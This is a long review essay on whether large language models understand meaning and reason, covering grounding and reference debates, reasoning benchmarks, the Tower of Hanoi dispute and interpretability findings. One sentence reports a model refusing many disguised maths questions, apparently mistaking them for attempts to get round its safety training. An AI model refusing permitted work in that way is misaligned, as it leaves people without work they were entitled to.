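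Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that an AND-gate in an electrical circuit follows the same pattern, giving a 1 only when both inputs are 1, but doesn't mean anything. They say the pattern amounts to the word "and" only if it joins statements that could be true or false, and they deny that a model's outputs are such statements.

This seems right about the gate, but the gate follows only one rule. A model that handles "and" also handles "because", "unless", "umbrella" and "soaked", and can answer questions about what to expect if you leave the umbrella at home. Someone who thinks inferential role is enough for meaning will say that the model's statements get their content from the inferential connections among all these words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need another reason to think the statements lack content, and their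 main one concerns intentions.

### Borrowed reference

One objection to the second premise is that text is not just form, because it has a history. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing. They then imagine that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke knows of Peano only from reading that one line, which is wrong because Gödel proved the result. But Luke has still said something false about Peano, so his use of the name must refer to Peano.

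Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a speaker doesn't need experience of a thing, or true beliefs about it, to refer to it. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In Saul Kripke's version, which is also the starting point of Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a name passes from person to person along a chain that began with the thing itself. Similarly, most people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they say something false if they call an elm a beech. A model that learned "Peano" from human writing may be connected to Peano by the same chain as Luke is.

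Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on Kripke's own condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the last speaker used it for. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you have broken the chain. They argue that models lack even the implicit intentions that a child has when she repeats a new word. One of their reasons is that "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about animals or baseball, so nothing inside the model determines which it means.

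A word has the same vector whatever its meaning only when it enters the network. Schüle (2024) points out in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that attention then adjusts the vector to the context, so a difference in meaning is matched by a difference inside the model. It is harder to say whether that internal difference amounts to an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, though they warn against asking more of models than of children, who can refer to things without a clear idea of a speech community.

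Even if models do borrow reference, this gives them little understanding of what they refer to. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Similarly, a model that writes "that would be cruel" could be referring to cruelty without knowing what cruelty is. Mandelkern and Linzen defend only the claim that the model's words may refer, and they set aside whether the model itself does.

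### How much the pattern gives away

To learn what cruelty is, and not merely to have a word for it, a model would have to get information about the world out of the pattern of words. The third premise rules this out, and it is less obvious than it looks. You can sometimes match two things by shape alone, as when you recognise an unlabelled map from its coastline. Anders Søgaard argues that something similar is possible for language. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, he relies on the observation that the arrangement of words in a model is close to the arrangement of the corresponding things in perception and in physical space. (What researchers find when they look inside models is a subject of its own.)

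Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, offers an argument that this can't work, which he calls an ambiguity barrier. He treats a language as a one-to-one mapping between a set of concepts $K$ and a set of words $W$. What a model learns is a table of probabilities,

$$P_{ij} = \Pr(w_i \mid c_j),$$

the chance of word $w_i$ after context $c_j$. Now take a second community, perhaps of intelligent ants, in a world so different that its concepts $K'$ have nothing in common with ours. It is possible, Nissani says, that they have exactly as many concepts as we do, and that their table of probabilities is practically the same as ours. Since the choice of sounds and letters is arbitrary, they might even use the same words. A model that learned this table could not tell whether a word stood for our concept or the ants', so it would not know what any of its words meant.

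The argument depends on whether the two tables could match. Nissani supports this with the truism that what exists is possible. But the existence of our table shows only that a world like ours can produce it, and he needs to show that a world with nothing in common with ours could produce it too. This is easy to imagine with very little text. "Ann is taller than Bo, and Bo is taller than Cy" would make just as much sense if "taller" meant *older*. But if we add that taller people bump their heads on door frames, and that most people stop getting taller before they are twenty, the new reading fails unless we also change what "heads", "door frames" and "twenty" mean. Each further sentence makes the reinterpretation more contrived, and models are trained on trillions of words.

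A sceptic can always propose another interpretation, and it is hard to prove that none would survive. But people are in a similar position. In Hilary Putnam's example, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew any chemistry, nothing in an English speaker's head distinguished the two liquids, yet her word "water" still referred to the one in her own rivers. Similarly, a model's text came from us and not from the ants. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar argument about English\*, an imaginary language with English grammar and wildly different meanings, which they think would leave a model with exactly the same parameters. Their argument runs into the same two difficulties.

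Nissani reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers split about evenly on whether language models understand. His argument assumes that a model's training consists only of reading text.

### Models that learn from more than text

Developers train the leading models of 2026 on images as well as text, on people's ratings of their answers, and on the results of the models' own actions, so the second premise is false of these models. Bender and Koller used "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict text. They accepted that a system that could learn from photographs or records of successful conversations might learn meaning, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend.

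In their Java example, Bender and Koller took the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes tests that specify a program's expected output, and the two agreed that a system equipped to interpret those tests could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from them. Developers now let models run the code they write and reward the models when the code passes its tests. This supplies the data that Bender and Koller said was missing, so a model trained this way may well know what Java programs mean in their sense.

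English is a harder case, because a rater's preference for one answer over another reveals only a little about what the person asking wanted. Schüle thinks this kind of feedback does little to change a model's grasp of meaning, because earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. He notes that the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree. His evidence also predates models that spend much of their training acting on computers.

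*Grounding* may be too broad a word. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists five kinds that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) has three: perception, reliable channels of information from the world, and taking part in a community's practice of giving reasons. It concludes that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. On its account, people connected words to things, and models rely on the result. They can add nothing to it, and they detract from it when they make things up. The claim that models add nothing seems too strong for a model that runs a new program and correctly reports what happened, but it is more plausible for one that writes about heartbreak.

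### "Cruel" and "unfair"

Training on images may help a model less with moral words such as "unfair" than with "apple", because cameras can't detect unfairness. What a model would need instead depends on the word.

A woman blind from birth can know a lot about red. She can know that it is closer to orange than to blue, that ripe tomatoes are red and unripe ones aren't, that people wear it to be noticed, and that a red shirt can turn white sheets pink in the wash. She doesn't know what red looks like, and she can't sort the laundry by sight. But if she warned you not to wash the shirt with the sheets, it would be strange to tell her that she doesn't know what "red" means.

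A young man who has never lost anyone close to him may have read many novels and memoirs about people who have. He may know that grief comes and goes, that people sometimes laugh at funerals and feel ashamed of it, and that "at least he had a long life" is usually the wrong thing to say. If a friend's father dies, he may think to ring her a month later, when the other callers have stopped, which someone who has been through it might not think to do. But he may also misjudge how long her grief will last or how little she wants to talk, and when his own father dies, he will probably say he had no idea what grief was like.

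Both of them have experience that a model trained only on text lacks. The blind woman can touch and taste the tomatoes. The young man has missed people and been miserable, so he can work out what grief is from things he knows, as Harnad's child does with the zebra. Izzy is a closer comparison. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine him growing up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and they think most people would accept that his words refer to things outside. But even Izzy, if he is otherwise like us, can be lonely or afraid. He might understand "cruel" better than "apple", while the reverse might be true of a model with a camera.

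If the octopus can suffer, he has the experience that "pain" refers to, but he doesn't know that the word refers to it. So understanding "cruel" takes more than having been hurt. One also has to connect the word with the hurt, and with what the person causing it knew and wanted.

Text contains a lot of information about that second part. Suppose a teacher reads a boy's failed essay aloud to the class, imitating his stammer. To see that this is cruel, you need to know that the boy will feel humiliated, that the teacher knows it, and that teaching essays doesn't require it. People have written about all of this many times, often as the victims, and a model that has learned from their accounts can tell this teacher from one who reads out an essay with the boy's permission. But the model may have no acquaintance with the humiliation itself. Some people think that without this it can't really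 see what is wrong with the teacher's behaviour, though that is a claim about moral understanding more than about the meaning of a word. With the word "cruel", the model seems at least as able to describe and compare cases as the blind woman is with "red", but it may be less able to grasp what the cases have in common.

The meaning of "unfair" depends less on sensation. Suppose two sisters spend the same two hours clearing a driveway, and their father pays one twice as much as the other. You can see that this is unfair by comparing what they did with what they got, and language is good at conveying comparisons. The favoured sister can see it too, though she has never been treated unfairly herself. She may be slower to notice, since people who have been cheated tend to look out for it. If so, being wronged helps people learn to spot unfairness, but it isn't part of what the word means.

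The trouble with "unfair" is that there are no experts to settle what it refers to, whereas people who can't tell elms from beeches can defer to botanists. If the younger sister worked half as fast, some people would call equal pay fair because the hours were the same, and others would call it unfair because she did less work. A model learns the word from both groups. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make the reference of some of their words indeterminate, and they add that the same is true of people to a lesser degree. When the father asks a model whether he was fair, its reply can include a question about whether he meant to pay for hours worked or snow cleared.

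## Whether language models reason: the successes, the failures and what they show

The father who paid his two daughters unequally needs a model that can draw a conclusion from what he tells it, not just use the word "unfair".

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from premises in a way that carries over to new content. Suppose the father says that he pays by the hour, that both girls worked for two hours, and that he gave one of them $20 and the other $10. It follows that he broke his own rule. A model that reached this conclusion by reasoning should also reach it about a landlord and two plumbers, or about people and jobs with invented names, while a model that had only memorised the answer about the sisters could not.

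Pattern matching covers a wide range between recall and reasoning. A boy may notice that sums containing the word "left" usually need subtraction. He will correctly answer "Tom had nine marbles and lost four. How many are left?", but he will also subtract when Tom turns left and finds four more. He is responding to a word that often accompanies a loss instead of to the loss itself. But calling something pattern matching doesn't show that it isn't reasoning, because "if A then B; A; so B" is a pattern too. The important question is whether the pattern tracks what the answer depends on, and May asks the same question about moral answers.

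### Irrelevant details in school maths

Many people who deny that models reason rely on an argument from failure:

1. Someone who reasons to an answer is not moved by changes that make no difference to it.
2. Such changes do move language models.
3. Therefore language models do not reason.

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a group mostly at Apple. The paper counts something as logical reasoning only if it reaches a novel goal, since otherwise a model may just be repeating steps from its training. The group turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways and gave the questions to 25 models.

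Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered scores modestly. Gemma2-9b, a small open model, fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed. The original questions may have leaked into some models' training data, which would explain why models did better on them. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that a more suitable statistical test shows no significant drop, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions.

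Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested.

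| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The strongest of these models, o1-preview, did well when the extra clauses mattered, so it could evidently handle longer problems, but it had trouble telling which facts to use. This may be partly because it assumed, reasonably, that school maths questions rarely include irrelevant details. Another item asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, and plenty of people would get that wrong. o1-preview's mistake is harder to excuse on a question that gives today's prices, asks for today's bill, and mentions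 that prices were 10% lower last year. It took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Even so, the first premise of the argument is too strong, because irrelevant details affect people's reasoning too. Many people accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they already believe the conclusion. They would reject an argument of the same form that concluded that dogs are flowers. The usual conclusion is that people reason unreliably, not that they can't reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that a schoolchild who really understood the maths wouldn't be confused by a change of names. This is plausible, but showing it would require results from schoolchildren.

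A model can also have a sound procedure with a weak step. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, examined the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024. When it solves a word problem, it seems to first drop the names and story, then choose the operations, then put in the numbers, and finally compute. An irrelevant clause disrupts the choice of operations. Qu and Gomes corrected about half of the resulting errors by increasing the influence of a few components at that stage. The failures are therefore compatible with the model having an orderly way of solving such problems.

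The best models of 2026 are also harder to confuse, at least on a related test. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words or alternated them with the words of a different problem. Where necessary, they told the model how to undo the disguise. Accuracy fell by only 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mainly because Claude refused to answer many of the disguised questions, perhaps mistaking them for attempts to get round its safety training.

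Smaller open models did much worse, with average drops of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Some of this seems to come from trouble with reading. Models receive text as tokens rather than letters, so rearranging the letters leaves them with unfamiliar fragments. A model that fails because it can't read the question may still be able to reason well.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

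A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will assume he can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this assumption is safe with people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku he writes.

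They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each possible example or definition valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \implies f = f^*,$$

and no smaller set would do. A person who answers all of $S$ correctly must therefore have the concept right. But a model's interpretation may lie outside $F_h$, so it could pass the same questions and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

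One study tested seven models, from 2024 and early 2025, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, which the study reports as a 55% failure rate because its scale sets random guessing at 100%. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

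This behaviour is odd, but less foreign to people than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest, since many students can define iambic pentameter but can't write a line of it. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that giving a definition may be too easy a test of understanding, so they also required several correct classifications, but the models' later answers were only slightly better. They judge from examples that people who had the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but a comparison group of people would have been more convincing.

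They also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, asked them whether the example fit the concept. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (the score expected from guessing), GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. So the incoherence had nearly disappeared from some models by early 2025, although DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied concepts about as often as the others.

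None of this evidence comes from the models of late 2026, but it is still a good reason not to be impressed when a model defines a concept correctly, including a moral one. A model could define a conflict of interest flawlessly and still fail to recognize one when a supplier offers an employee's son a summer job.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 several of the same Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models that used puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and $N$ disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

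To free the largest disk, you must first move the other $N-1$ disks out of the way. Then you move the largest, and then you move the others back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1.$$

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, and 15 take 32,767.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, and with a few more the models solved nothing. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is also there. With three pairs the solution takes only 11 crossings, but Claude typically broke a rule after about four. Shojaee and colleagues concluded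 that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. At about ten tokens a move, the 15-disk solution needs some 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. Some cut their answers short, writing that this was "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always wrote a correct one. The Apple group had also marked models down for failing to solve river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

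Lawsen was right about the river crossings, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version, while pointing out that most models had already failed at three pairs. The other objections are weaker. Lawsen ran too few trials of the program for firm statistics, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall. Nor can the output limit explain a collapse at eight disks, since that solution fits in about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen, who had to correct an earlier calculation on this point, accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. (Claude Opus did most of the writing, according to Lawsen, so Claude had a hand in its own defence.)

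Perhaps the models understood the puzzle but made slips. If a solver gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with $N$ disks with probability $p^{2^N-1}$. At 99% accuracy per move, it would solve eight disks 8% of the time. At 99.99%, it would solve 15 disks 4% of the time. Critics suspected that the slips came from sampling, the random element in how a program picks each token. Shojaee and colleagues responded by running DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. Its performance then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles.

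A model can make slips without any randomness, so that answer isn't complete. But the timing of the mistakes also counts against a constant rate of slips. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first mistake usually came at around move 40. At that rate, roughly half of the 31-move solutions to the five-disk puzzle would contain a mistake, but Claude hardly ever got that puzzle wrong. So the extra disks seem to have made each move harder, as if the models lost track of their position in a larger plan.

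A later replication supports this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. But when they gave it only river crossings that have a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. That puzzle can be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs over and bringing one pair back, which keeps everyone next to their own agent. The model could therefore manage a long solution when it followed a simple routine. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

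Most people would also lose their place if they had to recite 255 moves without seeing the disks, and we would let them take notes before concluding that they can't reason. The models, however, could already write down the position after every move. The Apple group showed that reasoning models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out long procedures by themselves, even simple ones. That is a serious limitation, but it doesn't settle whether the models were reasoning when they solved the smaller puzzles.

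### Newer models on unfamiliar puzzles

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) addressed the objection about output length by generating new problems, including Tower of Hanoi puzzles, that were small enough for the model to write out the answer. On the hardest set, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by about 17% without tools such as code execution, so part of its success came from handing work to programs.

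Later models do far better at planning, even without tools. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compare language models with planners, which are programs built to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, such as getting a package from Paris to London with certain trucks on certain roads. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including stacking blocks, which the Apple group had also used. Some tasks had solutions of over 1,000 steps. The best planner, with 30 minutes for each task, solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, GPT-5 205 and GPT-3.5 none.

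Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string. This tests almost directly whether the models' reasoning carries over to new content, because it removes the familiar words but keeps each task's logic. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the Apple study, solved 93 tasks, down from 157. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, down from 245. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on memories of similar puzzles there. It never recognised the other four, where it solved only seven fewer tasks than before. The planners needed a tiny fraction of the computing power, but that is a difference in efficiency and doesn't show whether the models reasoned.

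ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is another test that tries to prevent models from relying on memorised answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. On the first version of the test, GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power. The organisers have since released harder versions aimed at the kinds of problem models still do badly on, so a low score on a new version doesn't mean models have stopped improving.

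### Success at the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models had reached gold-medal level by July 2025.

A model from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI each solved the first five of the six problems that year, scoring 35 points out of 42. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary English, without Lean to check them.

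Recall is a poor explanation of these results, because the organisers set new problems every year. Blind search with a good checker can't explain AlphaProof's success either. Lean tests only whether a step is valid, and there are endless valid steps that don't help, such as proving that 2 + 2 = 4 or that 2 + 3 = 5. Even if a proof needed only 100 steps, with ten valid options at each, there would be $10^{100}$ routes to try, so the system needs some way to pick out the promising ones.

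The models very likely combined techniques from thousands of older problems, as human contestants do. A sceptic might count this against them, but if a model can match patterns so abstract that they lead to a valid proof of something new, its pattern matching has the feature that was supposed to distinguish reasoning. It is hard to see what else reasoning could require, except understanding or consciousness, which are separate questions.

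So systems built on language models do reason, at least in mathematics. The proofs are evidence of this even if a model's written chain of thought doesn't accurately record how it found them. Searle could accept all of this, since he never denied that programs can manipulate symbols by their form.

The mathematical results also weaken the argument that language models don't reason because they sometimes fail. Even a brilliant surgeon can occasionally make a serious mistake. Failures still matter because we can use them to judge how far to rely on a model, and for which kinds of problem, but they don't settle whether it ever reasons.

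### When nobody can check the answer

A checker like Lean can help a model in two ways. In training, developers can use it to reward correct proofs automatically, millions of times over. When the model is working on a new problem, the checker shows which attempts have failed, so the model can try again. Models mostly get neither kind of help with moral problems.

Suppose a woman promised her father that she would never put him in a care home. He now has dementia and has twice wandered onto a main road at night. She is exhausted and asks a model what to do. It could write a persuasive case for keeping the promise and an equally persuasive one for breaking it, and no program could mark either one wrong. Developers can ask people which answer they prefer, but people in her position may prefer the one that lets them do what they already wanted.

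So a model's success in mathematics doesn't show that it will give the daughter good advice. Failures may not carry over either. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that a program can check every move in their puzzles, which may not be possible in less structured areas. If models seem to improve faster at mathematics than at moral advice, part of the reason may be that progress in mathematics is easier to measure. Without an answer key, it is harder to train a model to improve and to tell whether it has. A model's advice about care homes could get much better in a year without raising its score on any test.

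Parts of a moral problem do have checkable answers. Suppose the model tells the daughter that a promise stops binding her if the person she made it to would have released her, and that her father would have released her if he had known how things would turn out. It follows that her promise to him no longer binds her. Recognizing this takes the same ability as following a step in a proof, so a model that is good at proofs should be good at it. It should also be good at noticing if she applies one rule to herself and another to her brother, who made the same promise.

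But the daughter's difficulty is more likely to be with the premises. Perhaps her father would not have released her from the promise, or perhaps it shouldn't matter what he would have done, since he made her promise precisely because he was afraid of this. Lean doesn't prove its axioms either, but mathematicians largely agree on which ones to use, whereas the daughter and her brother may disagree about these premises. Even if they agreed on every premise, they might still have to decide how much a broken promise weighs against her health, which isn't a matter of deduction. A model that is very skilled at argument could make things worse by finding premises that support whatever conclusion she wants.

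Researchers can still test moral reasoning by adding an irrelevant detail, as the kiwi problem does for arithmetic. Even if they don't know whether the woman should break her promise, they know that the model's advice shouldn't change when she mentions that the care home has a blue door.

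## What the inside of a model shows about understanding and reasoning

A model that gives the same advice whether or not the care home has a blue door passes a sensible test, but it could do so for more than one reason. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. With a big enough table, the machine would pass any test of behaviour, including this one, but hardly anyone would say that it reasons. Someone would have to look inside the machine to tell whether it was looking up its answers or working them out.

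Researchers can study the inside of a model more easily than the inside of a brain. They can record every number a network computes while it answers a question, change some of them, and run it again. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity represents and how it leads to outputs.

### Directions, probes and steering

At each layer, a model's activity is a vector of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A widely used hypothesis is that a model represents a feature, such as furriness, as a direction in this space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as involving fur. The directions don't have to be at right angles, so a layer can represent far more features than it has neurons, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

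A linear probe tests whether a layer carries a given piece of information. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network distinguishes sentences about promises from other sentences. They run it on many labelled examples, record the vector $\mathbf{x}$ for each, and fit a direction $\mathbf{w}$ and a number $b$ so that

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

is positive for the promise sentences and negative for the rest. If the formula also sorts new sentences correctly, the layer carries information about promises. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activity in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. So a model may write something false while carrying the information that it is false.

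Researchers test whether a network uses the information by changing it. In "steering", they add a multiple of a feature's direction to the vector, let the network continue its computation, and see how the output differs.

### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding something to mean seeing how its parts connect. They argue that interpretability research has found three kinds of connection inside models, each supporting a kind of understanding.

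Conceptual understanding, in their sense, connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in photographs, and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

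State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, including facts that change. The main example comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip lines of each other's discs. One move can flip many discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on such lists, without giving it the board or the rules. It still reliably produced legal moves, even after an opening they had left out of its training.

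Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, learned to produce legal moves. Li and colleagues used probes on its internal activations to recover the state of the squares, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues later found that the network encodes the board more simply than this work had suggested, marking discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When researchers altered the encoded board, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

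Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one method that generates them all. Beckmann and Queloz's best example is a network small enough for researchers to fully work out what it does.

### A network that learns to add

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn of 113 plus 13, so the answer is 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network on some of them and kept others back to test it.

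The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, so it had evidently memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this "grokking". Here it depended on weight decay, a penalty that grows with the square of each parameter. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes a lot of large parameters, so the penalty favours a compact method if there is one.

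Nanda and colleagues found the method by studying the parameters. The network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle

$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi k a}{113},$$

where $k$ is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and adds two numbers by adding their angles, with formulas from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b,$$
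$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b.$$

A full turn makes no difference to a sine or cosine, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{113}\right),$$

which is 1 when $c$ is correct.

A single circle isn't precise enough. For 55 + 71 with $k = 1$, the correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. With $k = 10$, 14 drops to 0.85, but 47 scores 0.998. Adding the two scores helps because 47 scores only −0.31 with $k = 1$. The totals are 2.00 for 13, 1.85 for 14 and 0.68 for 47. These values of $k$ are only for illustration. The real network combined five circles, which made the correct answer stand out much more clearly.

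The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different points in training. Disabling the circle method showed how well the network did from memory, and disabling everything else showed how well the method did alone. The method had formed before the test scores peaked, and the scores finished rising as weight decay removed the memorised answers. So for a while the network contained a general method that hardly showed in its answers.

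### From Dallas to Austin

Large models are much harder to analyse, but researchers have traced some of their steps. If someone asks for the capital of the state that Dallas is in, a model might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". Or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Keller and Eisenmann describe how researchers traced which features fed into which in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another 2024 model. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to features for Austin, although the question never mentioned Texas.

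*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many experiments on questions like this. Early layers tend to identify the intermediate item, such as Texas, and later layers use it. Sometimes a model identifies the item too late for the few remaining layers to use it, and gets the answer wrong. Researchers can correct such mistakes by feeding the late result back in at an earlier layer. That would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised which cities go with which capitals.

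But models don't always take the intermediate step. In some questions, the first item is strongly and directly associated with the answer, and models often rely on that association. In one experiment that Pan and colleagues describe, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed these shortcuts.

### Unused information, shortcuts and clocks

A probe can find information that a model never uses. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand doesn't use her age for anything. The evidence about Othello-GPT is stronger, because changing the encoded board changed the model's moves. Steering a model by holding a feature at ten times its maximum shows that the feature can affect the output, but a push that strong may produce behaviour that the feature never causes in normal use.

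Models also use cruder methods alongside the general ones. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary wildly in expertise. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is around 92 while others work out its last digit, and together they give 95. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its encoded board near the end of a game, when rules of thumb are enough. Researchers have also found a mechanism in models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly but is overridden by others that respond to whether the statements are plausible. The resulting error resembles the human mistake about roses and flowers.

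A model's memory and its general methods are at least partly separate. When Merullo and colleagues removed the parameters that matter only for a few inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically. So a model can have a sound method and still reach an answer mostly in some other way. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should trust models less than people who try to explain many things by a few principles, even when both give the same answers.

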